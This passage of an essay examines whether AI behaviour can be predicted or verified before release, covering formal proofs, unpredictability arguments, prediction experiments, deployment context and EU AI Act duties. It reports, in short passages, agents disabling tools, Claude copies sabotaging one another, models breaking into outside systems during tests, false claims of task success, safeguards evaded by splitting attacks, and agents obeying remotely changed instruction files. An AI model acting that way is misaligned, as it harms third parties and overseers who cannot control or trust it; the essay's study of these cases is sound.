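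People still have to decide what to prove. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* notes that if each program needs its own specification, the human work grows in proportion to the number of programs. It proposes writing one specification for a class of tasks instead. This suits translation from one programming language to another, where the new program must always do what the old one did.

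None of this shows that an AI model will behave well. The retailer's assistant could run entirely on verified software and still grant every forbidden refund without causing a memory error. The software correctly multiplies and adds the model's weights, as instructed, but the refund decisions come from the weights themselves.

### Writing down "no harm"

Katz's team could write their specification in numbers. The networks took in the speeds and courses of two aircraft and output one of a few recommendations, so "far enough away" was a distance. Nobody can yet define "causes no harm" in numbers. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting someone, lying to them or trespassing on their property counts as harming them. Leben also asks how likely harm has to be before an action is forbidden. Almost any action could possibly lead to harm, so a machine without such a threshold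 could do almost nothing.

The retailer has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A rule that no refund may exceed the price of the order is easy to write as a specification, but a rule that the assistant must not mislead customers is not, because whether a sentence misleads someone depends on what they already believe.

Harm also happens outside the computer, so a proof about it needs a description of the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this the basis of a research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that a system should have three parts:

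- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof could show that the chance of a violation is below some limit, rather than that the system is completely safe, and the world model could include its own uncertainty. Supporters hope that AI will help to write the models and specifications as well as the proofs. A guarantee that depends on a model can still be useful, since engineers rely on mathematical models to show that a bridge will stand.

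Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In Dickson's view, they could at best cover rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. If the world model leaves out something important, the system can still do harm even though the proof is valid.

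The objection is stronger for some uses than for others. The movement of two aircraft over the next minute follows well-understood geometry, and engineers can measure how far the real aircraft depart from it. There is no comparable model of what a million customers will believe and do after they read a message, and proving that an assistant never misleads them would require one.

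## Whether a more capable system can be foreseen by a less capable one

Some researchers argue that people cannot predict the decisions of a system more intelligent than they are, however much they test it. If they are right, developers will get worse at predicting their systems as the systems improve. The argument is fairly convincing for exact actions in unfamiliar situations, but much weaker for results, error rates and simple choices, which are mostly what a company needs to predict before a release.

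### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He offers a proof by contradiction that it holds for superintelligence:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
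3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Even if every step is sound, the proof rules out only a perfect predictor. Somebody who foresaw 999 of every 1,000 decisions would not be the system's equal, so there would be no contradiction. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible, and the title of his journal version limits the claim to predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". The proof therefore doesn't prevent a retailer from estimating how often its assistant will grant a forbidden refund.

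The steps themselves depend on what help the person may use. A developer can often predict a system's reply to a message by sending the message to a copy. If the copy counts as part of the person's abilities, then a person with a copy is as capable as the system, and step 4 is false. If it doesn't count, the person can predict the decisions without being able to make them unaided, and step 2 is false. (Running a copy still works only for situations that testers can reproduce, and only if the copy doesn't behave differently because it recognises a test.)

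A person might need a month to work out a decision that the system makes in a second, but may have that month before release. Step 4 also compares the system with single people. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 1998, in a collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, that groups already understand things that no one person does. A system could be more intelligent than any one member of a developer's staff and still be predictable to the whole staff working together with good software.

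Finally, predicting a choice can take less ability than coming up with it. A patient who knows no medicine may know from past visits that a doctor will prescribe antibiotics. Staff who could not have written the assistant's replies to angry customers may still be able to predict that it will offer an apology before a refund. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest when the system produces a new idea, because a record of past choices is then less useful.

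### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A more careful version of the argument is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. This is how the principle is stated in *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. His editor rejected it and told him that nobody could write it.

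IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. If its programmers could have predicted all its moves without a machine's help, they could have played as well as it did by making the same moves. To build a program that played better than they did, they had to give up the ability to predict its every move. But they still knew that it would play to win and that it would beat an ordinary player.

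Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result.

The entry uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to explain how this can be true even though the moves determine the result. On each turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought improbable, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects get worse, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a mistake.

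Suppose you give Deep Blue's actual move a 40% chance on each of 40 turns. RandomBlue, which picks moves at random according to your forecasts, would choose all 40 of those moves in the same positions only about once in 10¹⁶ games, and a single bad move can lose a game of chess. Similarly, a tester's forecasts for each step an AI agent takes may be well calibrated and still predict the outcome of a long task poorly.

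Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best move, so greater ability can make a system easier to predict. For example, if a company's policy plainly entitles a customer to a refund, staff know what the company's AI assistant should do, and a better assistant will do it more often.

### When the goal is uncertain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, extend the chess example to AI systems that act in the real world. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that a person can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but can easily predict that it will win. They expect that the smarter an AI system is, the easier it will be to predict that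 it will achieve the outcome it was aiming for.

This prediction holds only if skill is enough to decide the outcome. Stockfish will lose with only a king against a king and queen if its opponent knows the standard checkmate. An AI system in the real world may also face obstacles that intelligence alone can't remove, though a more intelligent system will probably find ways around more of them.

The prediction also requires people to know the goal. Stockfish's programmers built it to win at chess, whereas a language model's aims come from its training. Suppose the retailer is 90% sure that its assistant aims to apply the refund policy, that the assistant achieves its aims 99% of the time, and that any other aim would lead to wrong refunds. The chance that it will apply the policy is then 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. If the assistant achieved its aims 99.99% of the time, that chance would rise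 only to about 90%. There is also a 10% chance that the assistant has a different aim, in which case greater ability makes things worse because it achieves the wrong aim more reliably.

People can try to infer a system's goal from its past behaviour, but several explanations may fit the same record. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies an observer who can watch an AI system but doesn't know its internal model of the world. The observer can't always determine what the system will do in a new setting.

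Suppose every customer in the retailer's tests had either a receipt and a matching order or neither. An assistant that checks only receipts would make the same decisions in those tests as one that checks only orders. The two would make different decisions about a fraudster with a forged receipt and no order, but the retailer could not tell from the test record which assistant it had.

The paper also calls a system weakly predictable in a new setting if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision ruled out is the dangerous one.

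Some predictions are possible even when nobody knows a system's goal, because many goals require the same means. Arbital's example is an alien machine with superconducting cables. People could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for.

### Bostrom and Nielsen's replies to Vinge

Vinge made a much stronger claim in 1993, writing that superhuman intelligence would put "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which things were "completely unknowable". The replies included Hanson's 1998 comment and others by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen.

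Bostrom objected that this claim meant people couldn't know what would happen, not just that they didn't, and so would have no reason to try to make the change go well. He thought the superintelligence's values were the best guide to what would happen, since it would have the technology to reshape the world to suit them. Its creators would presumably give it their own values, so there might be only a few likely futures, one for each plausible set of values.

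Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give the system values nobody intended. This exception now looks more important than it did in 1998. For instance, when researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the resulting model sometimes praised Nazi leaders. If developers can't reliably choose a system's values, they can't use their own values to predict what it will do.

Nielsen counted an event as at least partly predictable if people have reason to think some outcomes more probable than others, as they did before the 1996 American presidential election. By that standard, he thought it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. People could at least use physics and mathematics to rule things out. Signals faster than light are very probably impossible for any intelligence, and in 1982 physicists proved from facts known since the 1920s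 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. This suggests that people can discover new limits on a superintelligence without understanding how it works.

Such limits still allow a wide range of futures, and Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Hanson thought the future would get gradually harder to predict the further ahead one looked, as it usually does, rather than become unpredictable at a particular point.

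Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, replied with the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Although he called it foolish to bet, he ranked the possibilities. He placed a very rapid change driven by large numbers of small connected computers first, and no such change, because people fail to manage complex software, second. This ranking is hard to reconcile with a completely unknowable future.

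### The prediction problem

In an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is a more basic problem than alignment (building AI systems whose values match ours), because people must know what a system will tend to do to know whether it is aligned. They suspect that this "prediction problem" has no solution.

They accept that nobody needs to predict every action. But they deny that knowing a system's goal gets round the problem, because it depends on what a goal is:

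- If a goal is just a summary of what the system tends to do, people have to predict its behaviour before they can know its goal.
- If the system learns its goal in training, people can't be sure what it has learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might really have learned to prefer red floors, and start painting every floor red once it gets some paint.
- If programmers could write a goal directly into the system, knowing it would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to build a generally intelligent system that way.

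Their main argument is about deliberation, the weighing of reasons before a decision:

1. No intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before going through it.
2. A method for predicting whether a system will be safe must be simpler than the system. A sufficiently intelligent system could therefore use the method on itself, and would know the result of its safety-relevant deliberations in advance.
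3. So no such method exists for a sufficiently intelligent system.

The most damaging of the objections that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss is that safety may not require certainty. People often predict their own choices with high probability, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their argument doesn't rule out such forecasts, but they think that when human survival is at stake, forecasts need provable margins of error, which nobody can yet supply.

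Some people cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. A controller for an advanced AI system might then be as complex as the system and just as hard to predict. But a controller needs a model only of what it controls. A small program that stops an AI assistant from issuing refunds above the order price doesn't have to model how the assistant reasons.

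This example also weakens step 1. The assistant can be certain that it won't pay a refund above the price, whatever it decides, because the program will stop it. We can predict that behaviour will stay within limits without predicting the deliberation behind it, but it is difficult to find limits that cover every serious harm.

Another possible way around the problem is to build systems that can't use the prediction method on themselves, perhaps because they can't see their own code. The authors find this ad hoc and doubt that anyone could build a flexible learner with such a specific inability. Alternatively, the method might need more computing power than the system does without being intelligent itself, so the system might be unable to run it. The authors call this possibility purely speculative.

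They say their argument rests on intuition, and they don't think it should discourage safety research. They suspect it is one case of a general trade-off, in which more intelligent systems are always harder to predict.

### Predicting capable models with a simple formula

Experiments can test this suspicion, and one recent result is evidence against it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried to predict the decisions of nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which way the results of social science experiments would go. For each of these tasks, each model answered 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases.

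The researchers assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, could represent a model's belief about a case, such as how likely the patient is to have the disease. The probability P that the model chooses a particular action is then:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

Each question has its own fitted α and β. A large β means that the model almost always acts when its belief is above some threshold and almost never acts when it is below.

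Researchers estimated z from a model's answers to questions about probability, then used it to predict the model's decisions in a new case. For the most capable models, the forecasts put pairs of outcomes in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They were also more easily swayed by wording, and often needed a stronger belief to act when the question described the action as a bet.

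The formula is far simpler than the models, yet it predicted the best ones most accurately. But the test involved single decisions with two or a few options, and the observer could first ask the model about the same case. A system that hides its intentions might not answer honestly. Smolin and Wilder also found that, in two of the models, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow, so an observer who hasn't seen that reasoning will predict less accurately.

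### Weaker models predicting stronger ones

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models predict other models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in only one or two details, such as a patient's age. Each predictor saw a model's yes-or-no answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, sometimes with the help of the model's explanation for its first answer. The results below are averages over five predictors, most of them smaller than the leading models they were predicting:

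| Model being predicted | Correct without its explanation | Correct with its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (very small) | 65.7% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% |

The leading models were no harder to predict than the small ones, but the predictor's ability mattered. Without explanations, the weakest predictor was right 65.0% of the time and the strongest 79.4%. Many errors came from predicting that an answer would change when it didn't, which is a fault in the predictor rather than a sign that the other model is unpredictable.

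In 7.7% of cases, GPT-5.2's explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Explanations may help less with strange behaviour, which testers most need to predict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes in replies to open-ended requests, using five predictors ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from the two models it studied didn't improve the predictions. After the researchers trained those models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones' predictions worse, because the explanations were confident, specific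 and often wrong.

A model may also be poor at predicting its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how they would act in various situations and concluded that their self-descriptions are generic. Mayne and colleagues found a model's own explanations slightly more useful than another model's. But they asked models to explain particular answers, which may be easier than describing general tendencies.

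The behaviour of existing models can also be a better guide to a new model than human behaviour is. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) fitted simple programs to how humans and language models played a strategic game. Programs fitted to some language models predicted certain others almost as well as programs fitted to those models directly, while a program fitted to human players did significantly worse.

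These experiments all predict choices, whereas *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried to predict the abilities of newer models. Language models acting as judges compared how new and older models had solved tasks that the best older models could already do. The researchers used these comparisons to estimate how well the new models would do on harder tasks. Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than for a forecast based on benchmark scores alone. That forecast was easy to beat, though, because it assumed that every new model would be as good as the average older one.

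The method was also less reliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple forecast in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which developers had trained to work through problems at length before answering. A developer that has just changed its training methods therefore has less reason to trust forecasts based on its older models, even if they were accurate before.

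## Behaviour that depends on what happens after release

An AI system's behaviour depends on the model, its inputs and its surroundings, meaning the tools, permissions, instructions and other software it runs with. Users supply most of the inputs after release, and companies keep changing the surroundings. So even a developer that could predict every decision its model would make in a given situation wouldn't know which situations the model will face. This is the third sense of "unknowable", in which the facts a prediction depends on don't exist yet.

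Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. A system's overall failure rate is a weighted average:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the failure rate in one kind of situation and w₁ is that situation's share of real use. Tests can estimate each r, but users determine each w. Suppose the retailer's assistant grants a forbidden refund in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 5% of those where the customer sends a forged receipt:

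| Share of conversations with a forged receipt | Forbidden refunds per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15 |
| 2% | 110 |
| 10% | 509 |

The model is the same in every row. The tests still show that the rate can't exceed 5% if every conversation is of one of these two kinds, but that limit doesn't apply to kinds of situations that nobody has tested.

### Safety and the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment may be ordinary office business or an attack, depending on the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing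 to write any emails. So even a perfect prediction of a model's words may not reveal whether they will do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mostly about misuse, and they think the argument is weaker for accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual material involving children. Cullen (2024) objects to blanket statements in a reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides are not far apart, since Narayanan and Kapoor think testing models has some use.

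Engineers in older industries already test systems in their context of use. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, speed limits and weather (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). A general-purpose model has no such list of conditions, and its engineers "cannot possibly anticipate and test for" every use (Hadfield and Clark, 2026, *Regulatory Markets*). The retailer is better placed than the developer to test the model, because it has one use in mind.

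### AI Dungeon

Users can use even a narrow product for other purposes. AI Dungeon, from the startup Latitude, was a text adventure game in which players typed what their character did and a language model wrote what happened next. The game launched in December 2019 with a freely available OpenAI model and moved to the more powerful GPT-3 in July 2020. Ganguli and colleagues note that players could steer the game to any topic with the right inputs, so it gave them general access to GPT-3.

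In April 2021 OpenAI's new monitoring system revealed that some players of AI Dungeon were getting the game to write sexual stories involving children, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). OpenAI demanded immediate action from Latitude, the game's developer. Latitude rushed out a crude filter, and players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" set it off.

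Much of the problem with AI Dungeon was foreseeable, although nobody could have known in 2019 exactly what players would type. Within days of the launch, a Latitude founder acknowledged that players had sent in disturbing examples, and in the game's early months players reported that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters, but not Latitude. In *OpenAI and Filters*, the company later admitted that the text it had used to adapt the model contained unsafe material, and said that OpenAI's own model had the same fault. The game therefore produced such content even for some players who hadn't asked for it. Latitude could have predicted this part of the behaviour by screening its own training text beforehand.

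### New tools, memory and instructions

Giving a model tools and permissions changes the effects its mistakes can have. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents involving deployed agents into 12 kinds of failure. It finds that what users can see, stop and undo when something goes wrong depends on how a company sets up the agent, not only on the model. A missing tool can matter as much as an extra one. In *Agents of Chaos*, a series of case studies, an agent trying to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program.

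Hazards in an AI system's surroundings can also combine, so a company that tests them one at a time will probably miss some failures. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models with and without hazards such as faulty tools and planted malicious instructions. When several hazards were present, the share of runs with unintended side effects rose from 1.5% to 20.0%, and the share with false claims of success rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. Of the failures in these combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs with a single hazard, though some of those may be due to chance.

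Sometimes an agent gets new instructions from strangers after release. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Most of its members run on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that once an owner installs the Moltbook add-on, the agent downloads a file of instructions from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follows it. Whoever controls the file can change what all these agents do without changing their models.

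Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within 72 hours, though *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that security researchers traced them to only about 17,000 human owners. A developer testing a model in 2025 could not have included Moltbook's instructions, which didn't exist yet, but could have tested how readily the model obeys instructions from a website.

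An agent with a memory also changes as it works. After six months of conversations, the retailer's assistant may have notes that it was never tested with. And the developer may replace or adjust the model itself, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic.

### Attackers and other agents

Attackers choose their inputs after seeing the defences. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a recent case in which a hacking group got past a system's safeguards by dividing a cyberattack among several AI agents. Testers can try the known trick of splitting a harmful job into smaller steps, but they can measure resistance only to tricks they know or invent. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often.

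Other AI agents can cause trouble even when no one is attacking the system. In August 2026 Anthropic published eight experiments in which several copies of its model Claude shared an environment. In one, described in *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), three identical copies had access to the same program on another machine. Anthropic had told each to rewrite it in a different programming language and had not mentioned the other copies. Within four hours of noticing one another they were fighting, according to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026). They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's. In other runs, according to an Anthropic passage quoted on the skybrian-links blog, the agents realised that their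 instructions conflicted and stopped escalating.

Testing one copy alone would not have revealed the fight. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that tests of single agents generally can't predict coordination failures. If the agents already exist, testers can still find these failures with effort, as Anthropic's experiment shows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents as they will be deployed and letting them interact over many rounds, because such failures take time to develop.

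The amount of testing needed rises quickly with the number of agents. Twenty different agents can form 190 pairs and over a million groups of two or more. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that engineers normally fix the connection between two components in advance and can test it, whereas agents write their messages to one another as they go. The retailer can test its assistant with the shopping agents its customers use today, but not with those that other companies will release next year.

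### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. If an insurer refuses to cover a bad driver, the driver learns that the insurer expects another accident, and may take more care and prove it wrong. The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, gives this example and then argues that some choices can't be predicted even in secret:

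1. Somebody has at least two options and wants above all to do something other than what a predictor expects.
2. This person knows all the information the predictor is using, and has time to work out what it implies.
3. If the information implied that the person would choose A, the person would work this out and choose something else.
4. The information therefore implies a false prediction or none at all.

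The chooser can work out the prediction without being told, so keeping it secret doesn't help the predictor. Scriven notes that programming a computer with the same motive would be simple, so the argument applies to AI systems too.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument has a hidden premise, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor must work out what the chooser will do, which depends on the chooser's calculations, and the chooser must work out what the predictor will conclude. The more one calculates, the more the other has to, and there may be no amount of calculation that lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction succeeds. For any given predictor, there could be a chooser it can't predict, but it doesn't follow that there could be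 a chooser that no predictor can predict.

The reply works well for an AI agent before release, because the developer can run copies of the agent, usually has far more computing power than it has, and doesn't have to show it the forecast. An agent that wanted to be unpredictable would do better to choose at random, a strategy Scriven also discusses. The developer could still predict how often it would choose each option.

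The reply is less reassuring about fraudsters, who don't have to reproduce the retailer's calculations because they can see from its defences what it expects. If it checks receipts carefully, they will try something else. Scriven observes that acting on a secret prediction tends to give it away, and advises a predictor with good secret information to save it until there is a lot to gain. The argument doesn't apply to most customers, who want a refund and don't care whether the retailer predicted it.

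In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper gave a different reason why the future is hard to foresee. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will only discover later. This is because describing a future discovery in full would require having already made it.

Popper's argument applies to new ways of tricking an AI assistant. A tester who predicts a trick in detail has already invented it and can test it now. But people can often predict that some discovery will come, and roughly what it will be for. The argument also doesn't rule out giving an AI agent a problem before release to see what it discovers, although the agent may discover something else once it has new tools or information.

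### Steady crowds and known incentives

One objection is that crowds often behave more steadily than individuals. OpenAI's replay study gives this some support. Changes in what people asked had little effect on the forecasts, although misbehaviour rates drifted while a single model was in use.

A crowd can be predictable even when it hears the forecast. The economist Herbert Simon showed this in a result that Scriven discusses. Suppose 60% of customers with a problem would normally contact the assistant on Monday morning, but publishing a forecast of p% persuades some to wait, so the actual share is (60 − p/2)%. A forecast of 60% would be wrong, because only 30% would contact the assistant. A forecast of 40% would be right, but the forecaster has to know how people will react to arrive at it. Scriven replies that people may react abruptly, as when voters change sides once a poll puts a candidate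 above 50%, and then there may be no forecast that comes true.

A crowd's behaviour is steady only while its members act more or less independently, but a new instruction file can change the behaviour of thousands of agents on Moltbook at once.

A second objection is that people can foresee some harms from a company's known incentives, without any testing. If the retailer pays its developer for each conversation that ends without involving staff, the assistant will probably become good at discouraging customers from asking for a person. Moltbook needs activity, and it tells agents in its instruction file that "communities need participation to thrive", so a large volume of posts was predictable. Latitude sold subscriptions to a game in which adult content was popular, which gave it a reason to filter lightly. When it later filtered strictly, some players said they were cancelling.

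Incentives are a better guide to the direction of a harm than to its size, and the law or a company's concern for its reputation may counteract them. Incentives are also little help in predicting accidents that benefit nobody, such as an agent disabling its own email program.

### Unknowable or only unstudied

The last of the retailer's five questions was about the assistant's effects on the world. Some of these effects depend on facts that don't exist yet, but others are unknown only because nobody has looked:

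| Effect | Status before release |
|---|---|
| Whether customers solve their problems faster than with human staff | Unstudied: paid volunteers could try it with made-up orders |
| Whether it gets into conflicts with today's shopping agents | Unstudied: the retailer could run them together |
| Whether it refuses valid refunds when its developer is paid to save money | Largely foreseeable from the incentive, and testable |
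| How many people will attempt fraud | Partly predictable from past fraud, unless a new trick spreads |
| Which new tricks fraudsters will invent | Unknowable in detail |
| How it will behave with agents that nobody has built | Unknowable in detail |

Some effects may go unstudied because the developers best able to study them have reason to avoid finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a developer has little reason to build the strongest possible attack using its own model. If the attack works and the developer cannot prevent it, the developer must either withhold the model or admit to releasing something it knows is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead this kind of testing, though they warn that outsiders' funding can create biases too.

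## What the law expects developers to foresee

A company that avoids finding out what its AI system does may still have to pay for harm the system causes, because many legal rules depend on what the company could have known as well as what it did know. Lawyers call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would have expected it.

The legal standard is close to "knowable with effort", but it usually requires less accuracy. The retailer can foresee that fraudsters will invent new ways to trick its assistant, even though it can't predict what the tricks will be or how often they will work. A harm can therefore be legally foreseeable even when its details can't be known before deployment.

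### Foreseeable risks in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, that sorts risks by what companies can know about them. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, its published text of this rule, the provider of such a system must:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using it as intended;
- evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
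- evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale;
- take suitable measures against the risks it has identified.

Known and foreseeable risks are roughly those that the provider knows about or could discover with effort, and the duty to study data from real use covers many of the others. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance. This resembles stating an accuracy, but Article 9 lets the provider decide which threshold suits the system's purpose.

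*Recital 65*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act, describes foreseeable misuse as what people may reasonably expect from "readily predictable human behaviour". Players steering AI Dungeon towards sexual stories would probably have met that description, but a fraud that depends on a newly invented trick might not.

In the IFOW blog post *Inside the Black Box* (2025), Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on a committee writing standards for the Act, objects to the Act's whole approach. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Moore argues that nobody can quantify this when hazards are unpredictable and arise in unknown future settings. Moore is right about new kinds of failure, but the objection is too broad, because testers can often estimate the rates of failures that somebody has already identified.

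Many of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 9 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In early December 2026 the position is:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce their risks (Article 55) | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
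| Ban on certain systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 9, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 9, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Customer service isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 9 would not bind the retailer even in 2028.

The new ban has its own test of foreseeability. It covers systems intended to make such material, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards and whose design makes it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Because the outcome must be reproducible, a single image that nobody can get the system to make again would not be enough. Providers must also have safeguards to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so their duties grow as they learn of more misuse.

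Under the same regulation, if a business turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that business about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing, unless the provider has clearly ruled out that change. The retailer's assistant isn't high-risk, so the retailer would have to negotiate for the same information.

### The most capable models

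Article 55 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes actual or reasonably foreseeable large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. Developers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, sale or use. They must also report serious incidents.

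A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to look for other systemic risks and to include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A developer that follows the Code therefore can't defend itself just by saying that a danger wasn't on the list.

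### Whether the Act covers testing

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. After judging the documents both companies had provided voluntarily to be insufficient, the Commission sent them requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It later asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

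On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

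The argument that the Act doesn't apply is short:

1. Article 55 covers general-purpose models.
2. The Act's definition of such a model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second provision, Article 2(8), that also excludes them.
3. The break-ins happened during tests, before the models were on the EU market.
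4. The companies therefore had no duties under Article 55 when the break-ins happened.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews interviews about whether the EU AI Act applies to testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

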